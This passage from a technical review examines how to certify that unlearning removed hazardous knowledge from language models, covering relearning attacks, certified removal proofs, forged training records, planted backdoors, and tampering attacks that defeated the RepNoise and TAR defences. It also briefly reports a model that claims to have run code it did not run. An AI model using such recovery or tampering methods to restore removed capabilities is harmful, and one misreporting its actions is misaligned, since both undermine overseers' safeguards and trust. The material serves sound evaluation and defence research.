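where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, the unlearned weights should not be predictably different.

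Deeb and Roger tested Llama-3-8B with three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient difference, and training on wrong answers. They used three sets of facts that the model had picked up in its original training. One was dates of twentieth-century events, another was MMLU questions split by subject, and the third was a version of WMDP without overlapping questions, which cut 3,260 questions to 785. In each run they trained on 628 questions and tested on 157. They reported

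$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after training on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after training on } T}.$$

The rate was at least 88% for every method on all three sets, as long as unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on material it was meant to keep by no more than 5%. This ratio somewhat overstates recovery because it includes correct guesses. If the original model scored 60%, a model that only guessed would have a recovery rate of 42%. A rate of 88% would then mean a score of 53%, which is still about 79% of the original's margin over chance.

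The result was different for a fourth set, the birth years of invented people, which the researchers first taught the model by fine-tuning. RMU still had a high recovery rate, but the rates for the other two methods were below 35%, so the models they produced must have scored below 35% on $V$. A model that had never learned the birth years scored 31.2% after the same training. With a margin of error of up to 5.5 points, the test could not distinguish the results of these two methods from true absence of the knowledge. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added by fine-tuning are stored superficially and are easier to erase, so they recommend testing on knowledge from the original training.

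The attack had seemed to recover the information in an earlier version of the birthday data, where a few names accidentally appeared more than once with different birthdays. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, the researchers replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared for two of the three methods. A small overlap between training and test facts can apparently make a method fail a test it would otherwise pass. Roger's online summary, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, seems to reflect the earlier data, since it reports that no method came close to halving accuracy on any of the four sets.

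A reader of that summary objected that the test might be too strict, because removing everything about Harry Potter could leave a hole of the right shape for a little related data to fill quickly. Roger replied that such a hole would give him little confidence, because an attacker could fill it too. For a certificate, he is right, because if the held-out facts come back, the hole's shape must have held information about them.

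The test can miss knowledge if a method hides each fact in a separate part of the model, since uncovering some facts might not uncover the others. To gauge this risk, Deeb and Roger trained a model to hide certain birthdays while still giving others. The attack raised accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 35% to 83%. A more basic limit is that the test needs independent facts, and Deeb and Roger concede that it doesn't cover capabilities such as coding. Roger suggests that most skills depend on pieces of knowledge, such as Python syntax, that developers could remove and test in the same way, but he offers no experimental evidence.

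Researchers still use the test. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) applies it to pairs of models with nearly the same accuracy before the attack, because a rise in accuracy is hard to interpret when the models start from different levels.

### The same attack on a model that never learned

Another solution is to let the attack teach and measure how much it taught. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, did this with image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain from scratch:

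1. Train one model on all the data and a reference model on the retain set alone.
2. Apply an unlearning method to the first model.
3. Fine-tune the unlearned model and the reference model in exactly the same way, on the retain set and, in some runs, a few pictures from the forget set.
4. Compare their accuracy on forget-set pictures that the fine-tuning did not include.

In the main experiment, the forget set was 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. After unlearning, the models recognised about 50% of them, much like the reference model. Fine-tuning on the retain set alone then raised several unlearned models to nearly 100%, while the reference model stayed at about 50%. As in Jeon and colleagues' test of image classifiers, the unlearned models must have kept something that the reference model never had. Adding forget-set pictures to the fine-tuning data raised the reference model's score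 slightly, which shows how much that model learned from the attack itself.

On typical pictures of aeroplanes, the reference model scored nearly 100% before any attack, because it could recognise an ordinary aeroplane without having seen that picture. An evaluator who looked only at raw scores would have failed every model, including the reference model, which had never seen the forget set.

Siddiqui and colleagues also found that unlearned models resisted the attack better when their weights had moved further from the original model's. The researchers designed methods to increase this distance, and these resisted the attack much better than earlier methods. But the most resistant models also had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test pictures.

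A few researchers have made similar comparisons with language models. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) fine-tuned unlearned models on the TOFU forget set and compared them with a retrained model. Its method resisted relearning better than gradient ascent or NPO, but not as well as retraining. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) draws the same contrast for fine-tuning on harmless data, which should ideally not bring the target back in a retrained model but tends to do so in an unlearned one.

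### Certifying the difference

These experiments lead to a simple rule: certify the difference from the reference model, not the raw score after an attack. For an attack $a$, let $s_U(a)$ be the unlearned model's score afterwards and $s_R(a)$ the reference model's score after the same attack. The certificate should state that

$$s_U(a) - s_R(a) \le \delta$$

for every attack the evaluator ran within the stated budget, with the margin $\delta$ declared in advance. Two invented cases show how much this can change the verdict:

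| Score after attack (%) | Unlearned model | Reference model | Limit of 40% on the raw score | Limit of 3 points on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attack taught both models | 46 | 45 | Fail | Pass |
| The unlearned model kept some knowledge | 38 | 28 | Pass | Fail |

The difference can also be close to zero because an attack succeeds on every model, as the soft token attack did. The evaluator should therefore run each attack on the original model too and count only attacks that leave the original clearly ahead of the reference model, which would rule out the soft token attack.

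Damage to the model can also shrink the difference. When Ataee and Triantafillou ran a relearning attack on unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, the RMU model regained 27 percentage points on the forgotten subjects. Some other models regained little, but only because their general behaviour had already collapsed, so the certificate's limits on damage still matter.

A small difference shows that removal worked, but the release may still be unsafe. If a short round of fine-tuning also brings the reference model to a dangerous level, even perfect removal gives little protection. A developer deciding whether to publish the weights therefore needs the raw score as well as the difference.

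### When nobody can afford a reference model

Retraining without the forget set is feasible for smaller language models, although Shankar and colleagues describe it as computationally infeasible for modern ones. *Hubble* (2025) trained pairs of models with eight billion weights on 500 billion tokens, and inserted passages into the training data of only one model in each pair, so the other serves as a reference model for those passages. None of the three unlearning methods it tested, including RMU, made the model trained on the passages match the reference model on them while preserving the rest of its performance.

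A developer who can't retrain a very large model could test the unlearning method on a pair like this. That would give evidence about the method, but the certificate has to cover a particular file. The developer can run the independent-facts test on the file itself without a retrained copy, but must also check that training on $T$ doesn't help a model that lacks the facts. Deeb and Roger ran this check for the birthdays with a model that had never learned them, but such a model is harder to find for knowledge that is all over the internet.

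Another possible test compares the model with itself. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, look for behaviours that a model shows only in rare circumstances. They fine-tune the model on examples of a behaviour, updating only a small random share of the trainable weights, and compare the effect with that of updating all of them. A model that already has the behaviour should need fewer of its weights updated to show it openly.

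One test used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code that it did not run. Updating 5% of the trainable weights produced 64% of the full effect for this behaviour, but none for angry outbursts or recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that a large search had failed to find in the model. Updating all the weights removed this difference, so a stronger attack would have revealed less about which behaviours the model already had.

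An evaluator could similarly compare how easily an unlearned model relearns hazardous biology with how easily it learns an equally difficult subject it never knew. Kane and colleagues studied behaviours rather than knowledge, so someone would first have to show that the comparison works for knowledge. It would also be hard to match two subjects for difficulty.

Evaluators might also measure how much information an attack had to supply. Donoway and colleagues define the excess description length of a training run on $n$ examples as

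$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i \;-\; n\,L_{\text{test}}.$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the model's loss, in bits, on the $i$-th answer just before it trains on that example, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the finished model's average loss on answers to new questions. A model that guesses evenly among four options has a loss of 2 bits per question.

Suppose a model has hidden knowledge, and its surprise drops from 2 bits per example to 0.2 after ten examples. Over 100 examples, its excess surprise above that final level is 10 × 2 + 90 × 0.2 − 100 × 0.2 = 18 bits. A second model that had to learn the subject over 1,000 examples, with an average surprise of 1.1 bits, would have an excess of 1,000 × (1.1 − 0.2) = 900 bits by the time it reached the same level. Both models end up with the same score, but only the second had to learn much from the training data.

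These numbers are invented, but experiments suggest the same conclusion. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights can recover up to half of a performance gap. Donoway and colleagues compared fine-tuning a limited set of weights with fine-tuning the whole model. Limited fine-tuning began to perform worse at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained weight when the model already had the capability, and above 1 bit when the model had to learn it.

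The experiments tested arithmetic and reasoning, not unlearned knowledge, and the measure depends on the training algorithm. An evaluator would therefore have to calibrate the measure on models known to have or lack the capability. The certificate should name the stand-in the evaluator used, because any error in the stand-in carries over into the certified difference.

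## Statistical guarantees and what inspecting weights cannot prove

The tests described so far cover only the attacks that someone has tried. Certified removal offers a mathematical proof that covers every attack on the unlearned file, including those not yet invented. It comes closer than any other approach to what Kerckhoffs asked of a cipher. But the existing proofs suit small models, and they cover the removal of listed documents rather than the loss of a capability, which a safety certificate would need to establish.

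### The (ε, δ) condition

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, took the idea from differential privacy, a way of adding random noise to a computation so that the result reveals almost nothing about any one person's record. Let $A$ be the training algorithm, $D$ the training data, $F$ the forget set and $U$ the unlearning method. The method achieves $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-certified removal if, for every set $T$ of possible models,

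$$\Pr[U(A(D), D, F) \in T] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D \setminus F) \in T] + \delta,$$

and if the same holds with the two probabilities exchanged. Guo and colleagues wrote this for one deleted example, and later papers extended it to sets.

The left side is the probability that unlearning produces a model in $T$, and the probability on the right is the same for retraining without the forget set. $T$ can be any set of weight files, such as all those whose models answer a certain question correctly. The parameter $\varepsilon$ limits the ratio between the two probabilities, so at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ one can exceed the other by about 10.5%. The parameter $\delta$ is a small extra allowance, roughly the probability that this limit fails. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, unlearning is exact.

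An attacker can detect deleted training data even when the unlearned weights are close to the retrained ones. Guo and colleagues give the example of a simple model with one weight for each training example, where a weight stays at zero unless its example was in the data. An unlearning method might shrink such a weight to 0.001. The weights would then be almost identical to the retrained ones, but anyone reading them could tell that the example had been in the data. Random noise larger than 0.001 would hide the difference.

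Their own method combines a correction with noise. It replaces the trained weights $\mathbf{w}^*$ with

$$\mathbf{w}^- = \mathbf{w}^* + H^{-1}\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ measures how hard the deleted example was pulling on the weights and $H$ describes the curvature of the loss (the training error) on the remaining data. This step lands close to where retraining would have ended, and noise added during the original training masks the remaining gap. On a model that tells handwritten 3s from 8s, removal took 0.04 seconds and retraining 15.6. On a scene-recognition task, they could remove more than 10,000 examples before having to retrain, at the price of a fall in accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%.

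### One bound for every attack

Suppose an attacker downloads the unlearned file and fine-tunes it, deletes some weights and searches for a prompt that breaks it. Let $T$ be the set of weight files on which this whole sequence succeeds. The condition holds for every $T$, so it holds for this one:

$$\Pr[\text{success on the unlearned model}] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{success on the retrained model}] + \delta.$$

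If the attacker makes random choices, the bound holds for each possible choice and therefore on average. Statisticians call such operations post-processing because they start from the published result and have no further access to the deleted data, and no post-processing can weaken the guarantee.

If $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.01$ and an attack succeeds 5% of the time on the retrained model, it succeeds at most 1.105 × 5% + 1%, or about 6.5%, of the time on the unlearned model. The bound rises to 14.6% at $\varepsilon = 1$ and passes 100% at $\varepsilon = 3$, where it rules nothing out. It also accounts for attacks that teach the model the capability, because they raise the success rate on both models.

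The attacker may know the method, its settings, the forget set and the distribution of the noise. Only the random numbers drawn have to stay secret, since an attacker who knew them could subtract them. Unlike a cipher's key, these numbers are never needed again, so the developer can destroy them.

The proof does not cover an attacker who also holds the original model, because it assumes that the unlearned file is the attacker's only source of information about the forget set. An attacker with both files can compare them to see what changed. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, cite two earlier teams that used this difference to identify or reconstruct deleted examples. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) describes extracting data from language models even after exact unlearning. An attacker who wants a dangerous capability can more easily use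 the original model directly. A guarantee for an open-weight model therefore gives little protection if the developer has already published a version that has the capability.

### What the proof requires

The proof by Guo and colleagues works for models with a convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Retraining would end at that point, and the proof shows that a short step lands near it. A language model's loss has many low points, and nobody can say which one retraining would have reached.

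Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* with a method that needs no assumption about the shape of the loss. It limits the size of the weights or of each update, fine-tunes on the retain set and adds noise at every step until it meets the proof's target. Ordinary fine-tuning then repairs the model. On an image classifier with about 20,000 weights, at $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the method reached 40% accuracy after 10 passes through the data, compared with 18% for retraining. In one run, accuracy fell almost to zero during the noisy phase, then overtook retraining within about one pass. So a model can quickly recover its general ability after provably unlearning its forget set.

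Koloskova and colleagues warn that large numbers of weights make the method harder to apply. The simplest scheme they compare against shows the reason. It treats the weights as one long vector, shrinks the vector to a length of at most $C$, and adds noise to each weight with standard deviation

$$\sigma = \frac{C\sqrt{8\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon} \approx 9.7\,C$$

at the settings above. The length of the whole noise vector is about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ for $d$ weights. That is some 1,400 times the length of the model's own vector for 20,000 weights, and some 800,000 times for seven billion. Spreading the noise over many steps needs far less of it, but the total still grows with the number of weights.

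In a larger experiment, they kept most of an image model fixed and applied unlearning only to a small network on top. They could still certify the whole model because the fixed part had learned from public data that nobody had asked to delete. A developer who wants to remove knowledge of hazardous biology can't take this shortcut if the model learned it during its original training.

Another option is to train the model with differential privacy from the start, so that no single example has much influence and nothing needs removing later. But the protection weakens as the forget set grows. A guarantee of $\varepsilon$ for one example becomes $k\varepsilon$ for $k$ examples, so $\varepsilon = 0.1$ becomes 100 for a thousand examples. When Koloskova and colleagues tried this on a task with 100 image classes, accuracy never passed 20% even with $\varepsilon = 50$, while their method reached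 60% with $\varepsilon = 1$.

Differential privacy has to hide differences between any two similar datasets, but unlearning only has to match retraining on one retain set. In *Less Noise, Same Certificate*, Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal (2026) use this difference to give the same guarantee with less noise on standard statistical problems. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) refines the noisy fine-tuning of Koloskova and colleagues to preserve more accuracy. However, the survey *SoK* (2026) finds that many proofs for neural networks still assume smooth losses or well-behaved curvature, which modern networks may not have.

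None of these papers gives a noise-based proof for a model with billions of weights. The alternative at that scale is exact deletion, which *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) describes for language models whose developers kept a detailed record of training.

A proof can also fail without warning when its assumptions don't hold. Sarmasarkar and colleagues built a test for this. In each run, they secretly added half of the candidate batches of data to the training set, trained a model, unlearned those batches and tried to guess from the resulting model which batches had been included. If removal were perfect, they would guess right half the time. The more often they guess right, the larger $\varepsilon$ must be.

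One method's proof assumes a convex loss. When the method was applied to an image classifier whose loss isn't convex, the test showed that $\varepsilon$ was at least 142.5. At that value the guarantee allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about $10^{62}$. Methods whose proofs did apply gave results near zero. A low result is weaker evidence than a high one, because a better guesser might have produced a higher one. The test also needs dozens of training runs, which would be too expensive for a large language model.

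The usual unlearning methods for language models come with no proof, and attacks suggest that some couldn't have one with a useful $\varepsilon$. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (Naderloui, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used gradient ascent to unlearn chosen seven-word sequences from Wikipedia text. Its attack recognised up to 54% of the removed sequences while wrongly flagging 1% of those that had never been in the training text. If $\delta$ is negligible, a guarantee consistent with this result would need an $\varepsilon$ of at least $\ln(54/1) \approx 4$, which is too large to limit the 5% attack in the example above.

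### Listed documents and unlisted abilities

Even a perfect proof, like any comparison with a reference model, doesn't show that the unlearned model is safe, because the reference model may itself be dangerous. Suppose the reference model still answers 60% of the hazardous questions after an attack. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the unlearned model may then answer up to 67.3% of them.

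A model may rebuild a capability from harmless material, as Barez and colleagues pointed out. Hu and colleagues contrast such knowledge with private records. Nobody can work out one person's social insurance number from another's, so deleting the records that contain it deletes the number. Certified removal suits this kind of information, which is what its inventors had in mind. To remove a capability this way, the developer would have to list every document that contributes to it. Any documents the list missed would still influence the model, as happens when developers filter data before training.

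The proof is also about a procedure, whereas a certificate of removal covers a single file of weights. A file has no $\varepsilon$ of its own, because the same weights might come from a procedure with a strong guarantee or from one with none.

Retraining doesn't produce a single correct model to compare the file with, either. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, taught small language models invented facts and built reference models by repeating the training without the facts to be forgotten. When they retrained a reference model, its scores on individual facts shifted by up to 0.93 natural-log units at the 90th percentile, a factor of about 2.5 in probability. They also tried a certificate with fixed thresholds for damage and recovery, and the reference models passed it in only 1 of 45 cases. A certificate with a margin narrower than the variation between retraining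 runs would fail models that have nothing to remove.

### The same weights from different data

An auditor who wants to know which procedure produced a model's weights might ask for the training records. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows how a dishonest developer could fake these records to claim that a model was retrained without certain data, while leaving the model unchanged.

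Training usually proceeds in small batches. At each step the algorithm computes how each example in the batch would change the weights, takes the average and applies it:

$$\mathbf{w}_{t+1} = \mathbf{w}_t - \eta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\nabla \ell(\mathbf{w}_t, x_i),$$

where $b$ is the batch size, $\eta$ the step size and $\nabla\ell$ the pull of one example. The batch affects the weights only through this average, and two batches with no example in common can have nearly the same one. To forge a record, the developer finds each step that used the deleted example, draws many random batches that don't contain it, and writes down whichever batch would have moved the weights closest to their recorded next position. The weights stay the same throughout, and only the list of data changes.

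An auditor can check a training record by repeating its steps, but must allow small errors because different computers round numbers differently. With batches of 1,000 images, forged training steps for a small digit classifier missed the recorded weights by about $10^{-6}$. The error stayed below $10^{-4}$ even when the forger could use only one sixtieth of the data. Larger batches make forgery easier because averages over more examples vary less.

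Thudi and colleagues tested only a sample of single steps on one small model, and they accept that a stricter check might catch this particular attack. Still, they conclude that neither the final weights nor the recorded sequence of weights can prove that a developer left some data out. An auditor can hope to verify only that the developer ran a certain algorithm. They suggest verifiable computation, in which a computer produces a cryptographic proof that it ran a given program on given data. This proof wouldn't be enough by itself, because a developer could run the program correctly on the forged batches, so the auditor would also need evidence of where the data came from.

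Simple models can escape the problem. If the loss is strongly convex, meaning that the bowl curves upwards by at least $\lambda$ in every direction, then

$$\lVert \mathbf{w} - \mathbf{w}_R \rVert \;\le\; \frac{\lVert \nabla L_R(\mathbf{w}) \rVert}{\lambda},$$

where $\mathbf{w}_R$ is the best model for the retain set and $L_R$ its loss there. Anyone with the retain set can compute the right-hand side in one pass and learn how far the weights are from $\mathbf{w}_R$. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) describes unlearning algorithms that outsiders can check at about this cost. Language models have no such single best point.

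### Does the history matter?

Thudi and colleagues' argument is a serious problem for requests to delete personal data, because the person is entitled to have the data left out of training and no inspection of the weights can confirm that it was. A certificate of capability removal instead concerns what someone can do with the weights, regardless of how they were trained.

Two developers could release identical files, one after retraining without the hazardous documents and the other after keeping the old model and forging the training record. An attacker could do the same things with either file, so both files deserve the same verdict on capability, even though the second developer lied about the documents. If the forged record is accurate enough, it even shows that harmless data could have produced the same dangerous model.

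This reply is right about definitions, but a file's history is still useful evidence. An auditor can't try every attack, and a good record of how the file was made can rule out possibilities that the attacks would miss. Yang and Yeung's own tests depend on knowing that history. They made a model that lowers the scores of forbidden answers by a fixed amount and changes nothing else, and it passed the full set of output tests in 12 of 45 cases. They therefore limit their conclusions to models that nobody has tailored to pass.

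Access to the weights doesn't guarantee that an auditor can find hidden behaviour triggered by a secret key. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for a simple type of network, in which the developer draws a large set of random numbers and then trains one layer on top of them. A dishonest developer can use ordinary data and ordinary training, and tamper only with the random numbers. Anyone who holds the secret key can then change the network's answer by altering almost any input very slightly. An inspector with the complete network and all the training data can't efficiently tell it from an honestly built one, provided that a certain lattice problem is as hard as cryptographers assume.

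The theorem covers small classifiers and planted changes to their answers. Nobody has proved that a developer could hide knowledge of a whole branch of biology in a language model this way. But the theorem means that nobody can promise, in general, that a thorough enough reading of the weights will reveal what a developer has put there. An auditor could prevent this method by supplying the random numbers and confirming that the developer used them.

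### What auditors need beyond the weights

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need both white-box access and "outside-the-box" access, which means information about how the developer built and deployed the system, such as code, documentation, training data and internal test results. This information helps auditors trace a problem to its source and decide which attacks to try.

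For a certificate of removal, the main items would be these:

| Evidence | What the auditor can do with it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The unlearned weights, with permission to change a copy | Run relearning tests and other attacks | A planted behaviour may escape every test |
| The original model | Rerun the unlearning and check that each attack works when the capability is present | A leak would release the capability |
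| Code, settings and source of random numbers | Check whether a proof's assumptions hold, and look for keys or triggers | The developer may hand over code it didn't use |
| Training data and records of its origin | Look for hazardous documents outside the forget set, and train small reference models | The developer may have forged the records |
| A description of the running service | Find out which models take part in producing an answer | The developer may change the service later |

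The auditor also has to do the measuring. Naderloui and colleagues point out that querying only the final model can't show how closely unlearning matches retraining, so someone has to train models for comparison. If the developer supplies the measurements instead, they may mean very little. In *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) propose that a provider show a user how much the likelihood of the user's data fell between the original model and the unlearned one, compared with the change for data the provider kept. Three of the eleven unlearning methods they tried generally gave too weak a signal. Tiwary and colleagues trained those models further to widen this gap, and the audit score, which runs from 0 to 1, rose by more than 0.3.

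They present this as a way to build accountability into unlearning, and it may be useful for an honest provider. But a score that the provider trained the model to produce is poor evidence that anything else about the model has changed.

The second half of their method shows why the auditor needs to see the running service. The original model drafts each reply so that answers stay fluent. If the unlearned model assigns a draft a much lower probability than the original does, the system rejects it and has the original generate another without the offending words. Users may never see the forgotten material, but the model that contains it is still running on the provider's servers. A certificate for the unlearned file would not cover the original model, and an intruder who stole the provider's files would get both.

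Developers have good reason to be careful about handing over an original model with a dangerous capability. Casper, Ezell and colleagues suggest combining technical, physical and legal protections, such as letting auditors run their own tests through a controlled interface or work on the developer's premises under a confidentiality agreement. Under these conditions, an auditor can fine-tune a copy of the model without taking the weights away.

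## Certifying a cost of recovery instead of impossibility

An auditor who can fine-tune a copy of a model can always restore the capability, given enough data and time. Ordinary training on enough text about a subject will teach it to any capable model, including one that never knew it. Proud and Fram point out that an attacker with enough computing power could even ignore the released weights and train a new model from scratch, so no edit to the weights can make recovery impossible. A white-box certificate that sets no limit on the attacker's resources would therefore be false. A developer can at most certify that recovery takes more than a stated amount of data, time or computing power.

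### The work factor and three graded ratings

Security engineers call this amount the work factor. Saltzer and Schroeder took the term from older security practice, where it means the resources needed to get around a protection, and advised designers to compare it with the resources an attacker has. The toy cipher's four-number key, for example, has a high work factor for a clerk who tries keys by hand and a very low one for a computer.

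They left the work factor out of their eight main principles because designers of computer systems often can't calculate it. Intruders usually look for a mistake in the program rather than try every possibility, and nobody can predict how long finding one will take.

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to language models in *Risk Under Pressure*. They object that the usual success rates ignore how much effort an attack takes. The rate is 100% both for a model that complies at the first request and for one that complies only at the tenth. They instead measure an attack by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, which doesn't depend on the chip or its price.

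Three older schemes show how to certify resistance to a stated effort. One is the rating of safes, which *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses as an example, citing a 2010 document from the testing company Underwriters Laboratories. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. This delay is useful to a shopkeeper because an alarm may bring the police in that time. Nobody will interrupt an attacker working on a downloaded model, so a delay helps only if the attacker gives up.

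Another is the Common Criteria, an international standard for assessing the security of products such as smart cards. Under its 2022 edition, evaluators estimate the "attack potential" each attack requires by awarding points for time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access to it and equipment. They would give an attack on an open-weight model few points for the last three, since the attacker has unlimited access, the developer has often published the design, and anyone can rent the equipment. The rating would therefore depend mostly on time and expertise. A certificate for a model would also have to count training data, which the scheme does not include.

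The third scheme covers the erasure of disks and other storage. Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), in *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, set out the current edition, which replaced one from 2014. NIST, which publishes the guidelines, defines sanitisation as making access to the data infeasible "for a given level of effort". There are three levels:

| Level | What the owner does | Who should be unable to recover the data |
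|---|---|---|
| Clear | Overwrites the data using ordinary commands | Someone with simple recovery tools |
| Purge | Uses stronger techniques, physical or logical | A well-equipped laboratory |
| Destroy | Also makes the device unusable | A well-equipped laboratory |

By analogy, most unlearning methods only clear a model, because they stop ordinary questions from bringing the knowledge out. A developer who publishes the weights needs something closer to purging. Evidence from fine-tuning suggests that developers have often claimed to purge models they had only cleared.

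### A budget inside the inequality

Proud and Fram state the requirement for a model in mathematical form. Let $\theta_0$ be the original weights and $\theta$ the edited ones. The edit succeeds if

$$\Delta U_{\text{retain}}(\theta;\theta_0) \le \epsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}(B),\; f \in \mathcal{F}} M_f\big(\mathrm{cast}(a(\theta))\big) \le \tau.$$

The first part caps the damage to other abilities at $\epsilon$ (unrelated to the $\varepsilon$ of certified removal). In the second part, $\mathcal{A}(B)$ is the set of all attacks within the budget $B$, and $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of question formats. $M_f$ is the model's score on the unwanted capability in format $f$, and "cast" means rounding the weights to the precision in which the model will run.

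The second part requires that no attack within the budget score above $\tau$, in any format, at the precision at which the model is served. Each condition rules out a failure that their experiments had exposed, such as a model that fails direct questions but still answers yes-or-no questions correctly.

A larger budget allows more attacks, so the worst score can only stay the same or rise as $B$ grows. For a fixed threshold there is therefore a smallest budget at which the model fails:

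$$B^{*} = \min\Big\{B : \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}(B),\, f \in \mathcal{F}} M_f\big(\mathrm{cast}(a(\theta))\big) > \tau\Big\}.$$

This is the model's work factor. A certificate for budget $B$ amounts to the claim that $B^{*}$ is larger than $B$.

An attack that succeeds for 20 dollars shows that $B^{*}$ is at most 20 dollars, but a failed attack does not establish a lower bound. The set $\mathcal{A}(B)$ includes attacks that nobody has invented, so an evaluator can never compute the maximum, and each new attack can only lower the best estimate of $B^{*}$.

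The inequality also doesn't separate recovery from teaching, so an evaluator still needs the comparison with a reference model.

### Durability claims that outsiders overturned

Qi and colleagues show that an evaluator can easily overestimate $B^{*}$. They re-examined RepNoise and TAR, two defences whose inventors had described them as resistant to hostile fine-tuning. RepNoise pushes a model's activations on harmful questions towards random noise, much as RMU does, but at every layer. Its inventors reported that a protected model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. TAR first unlearns hazardous knowledge and then trains the model against simulated attacks, so that the unlearning will survive real ones. Its inventors claimed that it resists up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps.

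Qi and colleagues tested the model files that the inventors had released, using almost only the kinds of attack that the inventors had said their models could resist. The original RepNoise tests had presented the training examples in a fixed order, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues first changed only that order, shuffling the examples and running each attack five times. The published results fell within the range they observed. But at two of the three learning rates (which set the size of each training step), the worst of the five runs left the protected model almost as harmful as the unprotected one.

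They did the same with three of the original attacks on TAR. The protected model scored at chance on WMDP biology before the attacks. The TAR paper had reported that two of these attacks did not raise this score and that the third raised it to about 45%. In the new runs, each attack's best result was above 60%, close to the model's score before TAR.

Attackers can repeat an attack until it works, so one failed run means little. If an attack succeeds in 30% of runs, an evaluator who tries it once has a 70% chance of missing it. An attacker who tries it five times succeeds with probability

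$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 83\%.$$

At 95% confidence, five failures in a row are compatible with a success rate as high as 45% per run. An evaluator would need 59 consecutive failures to lower that limit to 5%.

The training program also mattered. Qi and colleagues replaced the inventors' code with Hugging Face's widely used trainer and kept the same settings. The attacks generally became more reliable, and the model protected by RepNoise became as vulnerable as the unprotected one.

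A small change to the training schedule also made the attack on TAR succeed consistently. Qi and colleagues traced this to the first few training steps, in which TAR seems to cause enormous updates that ruin the model before it can relearn anything. An attacker can avoid this by starting with smaller updates. TAR had therefore made one way of fine-tuning unstable without removing the knowledge from the model.

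Another failure required no change to the weights. An early version of TAR scored near 25% on WMDP biology when the questions were in the benchmark's plain format. Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's chat format and had people or another AI model pick out the answer from each written reply. Accuracy rose above 45%. A later version of TAR corrected this but became oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

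Fine-tuning on harmless data also broke both defences, as it had broken RMU. Training on a hundred ordinary examples largely restored the harmful answers that RepNoise had suppressed, and training the TAR model on TAR's own retain set largely restored its WMDP score.

The TAR paper reported the average result across 28 "adversaries", 20 of which used the same fine-tuning approach on the same dataset with different settings. An average suits a developer who worries about customers removing a safeguard by accident, but it is the wrong figure for a deliberate attacker, who will use whichever of the 28 works best.

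Qi and colleagues allow that such defences may still be useful, since they could make recovery harder for some attackers. They ask developers to name the modifications that a defence is meant to withstand, test that whole range thoroughly, and claim nothing beyond it. A defence that survives only a customer's ordinary fine-tuning would count as progress if the developer claimed no more than that.

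Other defences have the same problem. Casper and colleagues report that developers often say their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of hostile examples, but that in outside tests the best defences have held for only several hundred training steps. A certificate should therefore give much more weight to outside tests than to developers' own.

### Standardised searches for the worst case

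Evaluators can reduce the role of luck by letting a program search for the best attack settings. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) did this in *TAMPERBENCH* for 21 open-weight models and nine kinds of attack, with 40 trials for each pairing. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, according to how fully and convincingly a model answered harmful requests. For each pairing, they reported the highest harmfulness score among trials in which the model's result on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell by no more than 10%.

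Every model could be pushed above 0.74. Smaller trials on models with 32 and 70 billion weights gave similar results. The limit on lost ability was necessary, because without it the search reduced one model's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%, leaving a model that would help with anything but was much less able to. A certificate needs both this limit, which applies to the attacker's result, and Proud and Fram's $\epsilon$, which applies to the developer's edit.

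These experiments concern models trained to refuse, so they reveal little about models that have lost the knowledge itself, but they show why a certificate must state the attacker's budget. Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster against a weakened attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. On Qwen3-8B, this attack scored 0.56 without the defence and 0.07 with it. At full strength, the attack scored at least 0.82 against every version of the two defences tuned this way. An evaluator could therefore truthfully describe the same weights as well protected or unprotected, depending on the budget.

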